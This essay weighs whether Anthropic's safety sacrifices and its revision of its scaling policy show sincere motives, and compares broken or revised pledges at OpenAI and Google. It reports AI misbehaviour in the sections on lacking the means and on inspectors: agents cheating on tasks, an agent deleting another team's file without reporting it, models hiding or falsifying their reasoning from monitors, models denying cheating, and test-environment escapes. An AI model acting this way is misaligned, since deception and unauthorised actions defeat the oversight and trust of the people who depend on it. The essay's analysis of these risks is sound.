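Version 3 added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including models it used only internally if they posed significant extra risks. Anthropic would also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. If it justified going ahead partly by pointing to risks from other companies, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably, because the existing protections stayed in place and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest statement to a promise the company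 wouldn't keep, but noted that Anthropic would largely be judging its own performance.

### What people thought they had been told

Critics replied that the company had encouraged people to rely on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. He said Karnofsky, by contrast, had always described a weaker kind of commitment.

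Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had argued in 2023 that the policy made clear when the company would pause. He now replied that he had never said those conditions couldn't change. Habryka answered that a company that can change the conditions whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of that impression.

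In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the rule. He didn't think the company should pause just because it had once said it would. He still wanted it to face consequences, because people's anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing the promise. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a rule is bad. That would make it easier to fix bad rules, but it would remove most of the penalty that made the promise believable.

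### The frontier promise nobody wrote down

The dispute was especially bitter because many of the same people thought Anthropic had already broken an earlier promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed after talking to Amodei that the company had made this promise. The writer known as Gwern said he had the same impression after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build leading models for research but sell only the second best, so that its products wouldn't speed up the race.

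Anthropic's first two Claude models were weaker than GPT-4, which was consistent with staying behind the frontier. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said that it beat its rivals on most common tests. When people complained, some employees replied that staying behind the frontier had never been a commitment and was at most a strategy at the time.

There is little written evidence of a promise. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic said it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", which expresses a wish and leaves room for other aims. Some of the company's defenders think the safety community heard a promise because it wanted one. That is plausible for one listener, but less so when an investor, a writer and others report much the same understanding from separate conversations. However, they also talked to one another, so their memories aren't fully independent.

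A company that never made a promise can still mislead people by leaving uncorrected an impression that benefits it. Mowshowitz, who shared the impression, says Anthropic should have known that people were making major life decisions because of it. If Anthropic did know, its silence counts against its honesty.

However, the impression should never have counted for much as a costly signal. A company can deny an unwritten promise more easily than a written one, so it expects a smaller penalty for breaking it. An insincere company may therefore find it attractive to give such an impression, since doing so may still bring in recruits and investors. According to Habryka, employees had told him that the scaling policy, unlike any vague remarks about the frontier, was a commitment he should hold them to. Version 3 of the policy then dropped the pause, which they had presented as the more reliable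 promise.

### The price Anthropic paid

Amodei and the board approved version 3 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. News reports presented it as a retreat, but the dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked the same week, soon drew more attention.

No large customer or investor is publicly known to have left over the change. Anthropic lost trust among people who work on AI safety, and Nolan wrote in November that it faced mounting criticism from a community "it once counted as its closest ally". But those critics had other complaints by then, including the draft bill that leaked in October, so the policy change explains only part of their anger.

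If the change deterred 100 researchers, each worth $1 million to the company, the penalty would be $100 million, about a twentieth of the upper estimate for the cost of the six-week training delay. A long pause would cost far more than that delay, so breaking the promise was probably much cheaper than keeping it, and other labs could see this.

### Promises at OpenAI and Google

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. While the promise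 was supposedly in force, outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms, but kept a general rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. After The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI explained that it wanted to allow work such as defending software for the Pentagon's research agency. By June 2025 it had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

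In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier.

OpenAI found its limit on profits harder to remove. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap mattered little to investors while such returns seemed fanciful, but it mattered a great deal once OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company replaced it with ordinary shares in October 2025. OpenAI had to negotiate the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware because the nonprofit had legal duties. It had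 already dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and it gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on drone footage. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its principles, though it also lacked some required certifications. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the explanation, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Giving up a chance at the contract is still evidence about Google's motives in 2018, but we can no longer use the pledge to predict what work Google will refuse.

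### Telling revision from retreat

Companies need to be able to correct bad rules, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that the original promise was insincere. Three things help separate an honest revision from a retreat: whether the company announced the change before it needed the change, whether it also tightened any rules, and whether keeping the promise would soon have hurt the business.

| Change | Announced before it was needed? | Tightened anything? | Was the promise about to cost something? |
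|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Yes | Yes, reporting on risks | Probably, within two years |
| OpenAI withholds computing power | No announcement | No | Yes, chips were scarce |
| OpenAI lifts its military ban | No, defence work had begun | Very little | Yes |
| OpenAI adds an exception for rivals' models | Yes | Only conditions on using the exception | Not clearly |
| OpenAI removes its profit cap | Yes | Yes, a safety committee can stop a release | Yes, investors wanted it gone |
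| Google drops its weapons pledge | Unclear | No | Probably, rivals were taking defence work |

By these tests, OpenAI's failure to supply the computing power looks worst, and Anthropic's change looks much better. A company that wanted to deceive people could have kept the pause in its policy and judged every new model to be just below the threshold. Anthropic instead gave up the credit for its promise before anyone could show that the company had broken it.

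The timing is still somewhat suspicious. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in the same month that version 3 took effect, and Mowshowitz says he confirmed that the board had approved the change only "very recently". But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, and nobody has shown that the old rules would have stopped Mythos. When a company revises a promise shortly before it has to keep it, it is hard to tell whether the company has just learned that the promise was unwise or just learned how much it would have to give up to keep it. The timing of the ASL-3 change in May 2025, about a week before a launch, is harder to defend.

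New duties count as tightening only if the company carries them out. Anthropic met one of its roadmap goals, on finding weaknesses in its own biological-weapons filters, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is encouraging, although the company chose the goal and judged the result. By July 2026, Anthropic had also published four more versions of the policy, with marked-up copies that let outsiders check the changes.

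As a rough guess, suppose that 60 of 100 sincere labs in Anthropic's position would have dropped the pause, because they thought pausing alone would do harm, and that 90 of 100 profit-seeking labs would have dropped it. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then lower that to 40 per cent after the reversal. The reversal reduces the credibility of the company's future promises more than it reduces our confidence in its motives.

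### What later restraint can restore

Anthropic slowed down twice after it had dropped its promise to do so. In September 2026 it temporarily halted some reinforcement learning because AI agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). That pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI had already done the same, so it tells us less about Anthropic's motives than the six-week pretraining delay in November.

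Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe a policy like the old one would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic then delayed a frontier model even though no such policy required it to. In one way, the delay is better evidence about Anthropic's motives than keeping the old promise would have been, because a lab that pauses under a promise may only be avoiding the penalty for breaking it.

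If the November delay had a likelihood ratio of 2, it would raise confidence from 40 to 57 per cent, which could undo the reversal's effect on our view of Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but a six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing, is a weak candidate for such a pause.

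The delay did not increase what Anthropic would lose by breaking its next promise. If it announced tomorrow that it would stop at some future threshold, outsiders would still expect it to face only a few weeks of criticism for changing its mind. Repeated restraint would gradually help, since a company with a long record of keeping its word has more to lose, but building that record could take years.

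A lab can restore the penalty faster by letting someone else impose it. In the earlier example, a lab that would save $2 billion by breaking its promise could place $3 billion with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the lab failed to pause. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested a variant in which Amodei would sell OpenAI the right to swap its own shares for Anthropic's at a fixed rate. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic raced ahead anyway, OpenAI could claim part of Anthropic's gain. A law would create such a penalty for every lab at once, and the profit cap shows that even an imperfect legal duty makes a promise harder to drop.

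Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company will have to decide whether to name a condition for slowing down that outsiders can check, and what it would lose by ignoring that condition.

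## What a sincere motive does and does not show about safety

Suppose Anthropic commits in its January framework to slow down under a specific condition, then keeps that commitment at a cost that self-interest cannot explain. That would settle the question of its motives but not whether its AI is safe, because people who sincerely want to prevent a disaster can still cause one.

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman identified three reasons to trust someone. *Benevolence* means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit motive. *Ability* means having the skills for the task, so a person can have it in one field but not another. *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Someone can have benevolence without ability, as when a devoted parent lacks the skills to operate on their sick child.

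A costly sacrifice is mainly evidence of a lab's benevolence. It is also some evidence of integrity if the lab had promised it in advance. It is very little evidence of ability, since a lab can lose a billion dollars without learning how to control its models, although it may use the time it gained to learn how.

Suppose a lab is about to train a model that would escape its control. To prevent this, the lab has to notice the danger, care enough to want to stop, and then stop despite pressure from investors and rivals. If the chances of these are 60, 50 and 80 per cent, the lab has a 24 per cent chance of preventing the escape. Proof that the lab is sincere would raise the second figure to 100 per cent and the overall chance to 48 per cent, which still leaves the escape slightly more likely than not. If the lab also noticed danger 90 per cent of the time, the chance of preventing the escape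 would rise to 72 per cent.

### Misjudging the danger

People who care about AI risk disagree widely about how large it is. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, about whether making superintelligent AI safe would take a pause of ten years or more. Both thought the answer mattered a great deal to what Anthropic should do. The writer put the chance at 15 per cent and Hatfield-Dodds at about 5, and the writer conceded that at 5 per cent it would be hard to say whether this danger was worse than catastrophic misuse. The writer suspects that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for choosing low estimates, but found it harder than expected to prove them wrong. A sacrifice by either person would not show whose estimate was right.

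In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. If Khlaaf is right, Anthropic may have made real sacrifices for the wrong problem.

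A company can also care about misuse without caring equally about losing control of its AI. Anthropic's biology filters, its restrictions on Mythos, its ban on Chinese-controlled customers and its refusal to allow mass surveillance all guard against misuse by people. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not protect against a model that deceives its developers. The training delay and staff moves of November 2026 bear more directly on control, though the delay was partly meant to prevent theft of the model.

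A commenter on the same forum post thought Anthropic's leaders rated the risks from totalitarian regimes about twice as high as the commenter did, and that outspoken members of the company's alignment science team were closer to the commenter's view. This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why Anthropic has campaigned so hard for chip controls and why some of its safety researchers might want it to spend its effort differently.

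### Lacking the means

Even a lab that judges the danger correctly may not know how to prevent it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and researchers had no technical solution. Some expected to find one, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

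Reinforcement learning is part of the trouble, because more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, a lab may become worse at noticing danger as its models improve, no matter how much its managers care about safety.

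These sources were anonymous and worried, and worried people may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies were not very reassuring. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

Outsiders can at least measure how released models behave. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The test covers 25 such scenarios. The table gives some of the results, mostly from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic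 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 per cent |

Anthropic has the longest list of sacrifices for safety, but its model cheated five times as often as OpenAI's. Two days before these results appeared, CA23 had argued in Anthropic's favour that its models were "obviously" less misaligned, in everyday ways, than OpenAI's. One of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, and it's hard to believe that the company's motives differed that much between them.

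The ranking also depends on the test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and found the reverse order. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported that OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of attempts, and the two Claude models in 7.8 and 9.1 per cent. These were older models doing different work, so OpenAI may have improved its training since, or Claude may behave better on this kind of task. The institute thought cheating depended largely on the specific training techniques used, including alignment training.

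A low cheating rate is also weak evidence of a good motive, because businesses want agents that do the work they are paid for. But the results matter for safety. Cawley (2026) relays the warning in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

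Some of Claude's misbehaviour has affected real organisations, as in the three escapes from a test environment that Anthropic disclosed over the summer. According to a list by Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's letter to Congress, which it later retracted, blamed such incidents on a faulty setup and denied that they were a sign of bad goals in the model. Whether Anthropic's staff set up the tests badly or trained the model badly, the failure was one of ability and did not require anyone to wish harm.

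### Founders and the company they no longer are

Even if nobody had left Anthropic, the people who worked there in late 2023 would now make up less than 4 per cent of the staff. Nolan writes that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. The sacrifice of 2022 is therefore evidence about a small group that now directs thousands of people who had no part in it.

Founders of AI labs can't check everything their companies do. Amodei says he hadn't read the draft bill that his policy staff gave to Congress. Even if his motives were excellent, they had no effect on its text.

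Since Anthropic's stock market listing, its managers also have to consider public shareholders, who have seen the company's value fall from about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close towards $1 trillion. The founders and the trust can resist these shareholders. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who says people must therefore either trust them to balance society's interests or not. Some of Anthropic's own staff are unsure. Employees at several frontier labs told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that the executives would choose profit.

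### When altruism becomes a reason to race

Sincerity might even increase the danger. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 after leading a research infrastructure team there, doesn't accuse its leaders of greed. In a letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh describes Amodei as driven by "an immense care for the world" and says the company selects for altruistic people, but sees a problem in what such people conclude about everyone else.

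If Anthropic's employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify weakening a precaution that slows it down by arguing that a worse company would otherwise win. Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure it should work on capabilities at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

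According to this account, safety policies gave way too. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also kept offering businesses zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their requests, even though it had planned to end the option. Stored requests presumably make misuse easier to spot.

This reasoning depends on rivals being untrustworthy. If OpenAI's leaders also turned out to care about safety, Anthropic would have less excuse for racing them, so its staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of Altman. The incentive is also personal, because people who have built their identity on doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. Clever, well-meaning colleagues don't help much if they share this bias. Zarkesh noticed its full extent only after leaving and talking to people at other labs.

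A lab with sincere motives can still increase the risk of catastrophe if it overestimates the danger from its rivals. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they build superintelligence first, with every precaution, and 20 per cent if OpenAI does. If they can stay ahead only by dropping some precautions, which would raise their own figure to 15 per cent, they will sincerely believe they should drop them. But if OpenAI's true figure is 12 per cent, they will have made the world more dangerous. And if OpenAI's leaders think the same way about Anthropic, both labs will drop precautions, and the risk will be about 15 per cent whoever wins.

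Zarkesh is most concerned about the current negotiations over slowing down. Every method of pacing AI suits some labs better than others and leaves room for judgement, so it works only if the labs trust each other to follow its intent. Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection to a method that would take away its lead, and may not be able to tell whether competition motivates the objection. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic's hawkish attitude toward its competitors and China has already held back cooperation.

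The argument closely resembles Thompson's idea that Anthropic's belief in its own concern for safety lets it compete harder. But Anthropic delayed its next model in November knowing that this would shrink its lead, which a company fully governed by such reasoning would not have done. Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for the delay, for letting in outside evaluators and for moving researchers to safety work. Someone who has quit a job on principle may also have motives for thinking the job was harmful. Still, the letter gives a good reason not to treat strong benevolence as a substitute for good judgement about rivals.

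Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, accuses Anthropic's leaders of something closer to a lack of integrity. AI leaders acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. Soares argues that Anthropic's leaders don't act as if they believe this, because they do far too little to change the circumstances that they say force them to build the machines. He doesn't claim to know whether their reasoning makes it right to build them.

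His example is the September interview in which Amodei was slow to say whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", and insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes a statement whose signatories saw a similar contradiction, writing that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

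Amodei's position is consistent if he believes, as he says he does, that careful work can make the risk very small. It would then be rational to keep building AI and unhelpful to frighten people. But the position depends on whether Anthropic is able to do that work well enough.

CA23's essay describes what the position might lead to. In its account, once Anthropic has raced ahead and used its lead to pause for alignment research, it intends to let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", which usually means one decisive action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. The last step is the most speculative part of the account.

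The essay acknowledges that lasting safety is very hard to reach, that few people have offered a complete plan for it, and that this plan might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. But a company following it would have to judge correctly when its AI was about to become uncontrollable, then finish years of research, probably in less than a month according to CA23. Good intentions would make Anthropic more likely to attempt the pause, but wouldn't give it more time to finish the research.

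### The case for a careful competitor

Amodei's answer starts from the claim that developers can change how risky AI is. How likely a model is to escape or help a terrorist depends on how its developers train, test and guard it, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well lowers the risk from its own models and can also change how others behave.

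When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field strengthens Anthropic's influence on other companies but also speeds them up. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

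His critics accept part of this. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and Zarkesh says it has set important precedents. They disagree with him about how much harm Anthropic has done. Zarkesh believes that it has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese labs better models to copy, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Nobody has good estimates of how much either the better practices or the acceleration changed the chance of catastrophe, but if the practices lowered it by 3 percentage points and the acceleration raised it by 5, Anthropic would have left the world worse off despite its care.

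A second defence applies if the race can't be stopped. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says the best outcome would be a long global pause. If governments don't agree to one, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, pause together, and spend their joint lead on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. They would release a superintelligence just before the less careful companies caught up. A safety-minded lab that stopped alone today would lose this chance, perhaps without gaining anything.

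Irving replied that Alexander had attacked only the crudest kind of pause. A lab that paused as Irving proposes, and resumed training if nobody followed, would lose some ground but could still compete. He also doubts that it's easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which companies tend not to do.

Irving's reply seems right about short pauses, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading lab can withstand a small one. Alexander's argument is stronger against demands that a careful lab close permanently. But his plan depends heavily on the people carrying it out, who would have to recognise the last safe moment and stop there, even with a huge commercial reward a few weeks away.

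### Where sincerity helps

Motives matter most when a company knows something outsiders don't. Suppose a lab's internal tests reveal a serious fault in half of its models. Suppose also that a sincere lab would disclose such a fault 80 per cent of the time and a profit-seeking lab 40 per cent of the time. If a lab reports nothing about a new model, the chance that it is hiding a fault is still 17 per cent if the lab is sincere, and 38 per cent if it is profit-seeking.

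Anthropic has published a lot of alarming material. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic warned in a 4 June report that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model that evades human control entirely. Such a warning can also advertise how powerful a company's products will be, so a better test of sincerity is whether the company discloses things that only embarrass it. Anthropic did so when it revealed that its models had reached outside systems. The letter to Congress shows that a company can disclose an incident and still give too favorable an explanation of it.

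A sincere company is also more likely to stop when the evidence of danger is clear. Amodei gave up nothing by saying that Anthropic would stop, but the November delay makes his statement somewhat easier to believe. Sincerity helps less when the evidence is mixed, as it usually is. A leader who thinks rivals are more dangerous can then continue in good conscience, for the reason Zarkesh gives.

Finally, sincere people are more likely to show restraint when nobody is watching. This matters more now that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers wouldn't be there to complain about such a model's faults, and journalists couldn't test it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that believes this should take as much care with the models it keeps as with those it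 sells, but outsiders would have little except its motives to rely on.

### Why sincere companies need inspectors too

Mayer and his colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not you can monitor them. Inspection reduces how much people need to trust a company. Inspectors might find problems that an insincere company's managers are hiding or that a sincere company's managers have missed.

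Outside inspectors find more faults when they don't share the assumptions of the lab's staff. Suppose the staff miss 40 per cent of dangerous faults. If the inspectors miss half of those, 20 per cent of all the dangerous faults get through. If the inspectors share the staff's assumptions and catch only a tenth of what the staff missed, 36 per cent get through. The clever colleagues Zarkesh describes, who have the same biases, would therefore be poor inspectors of each other's work even if they were all honest.

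Asking the model isn't enough either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models that cheated in the British tests would not admit it when asked. Reading their written reasoning didn't reveal all the cheating, so the institute's researchers checked the runs directly. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't learn the answers from training data. Such work is still unusual, and most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, as InternetUA notes.

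Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it would be a mistake to let the industry police itself. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar government enforcement, he expects AI inspectors to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed. He cites a criticism that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away.

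Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, and a sincere company would probably let them publish bad news. But future managers might not, so even people who trust the current ones have reason to want a law that requires the company to keep admitting evaluators. Public testing can't replace embedded evaluators, because Gray Swan measures models after their release, and the models that most worry the employees who spoke to Axios have not been released.
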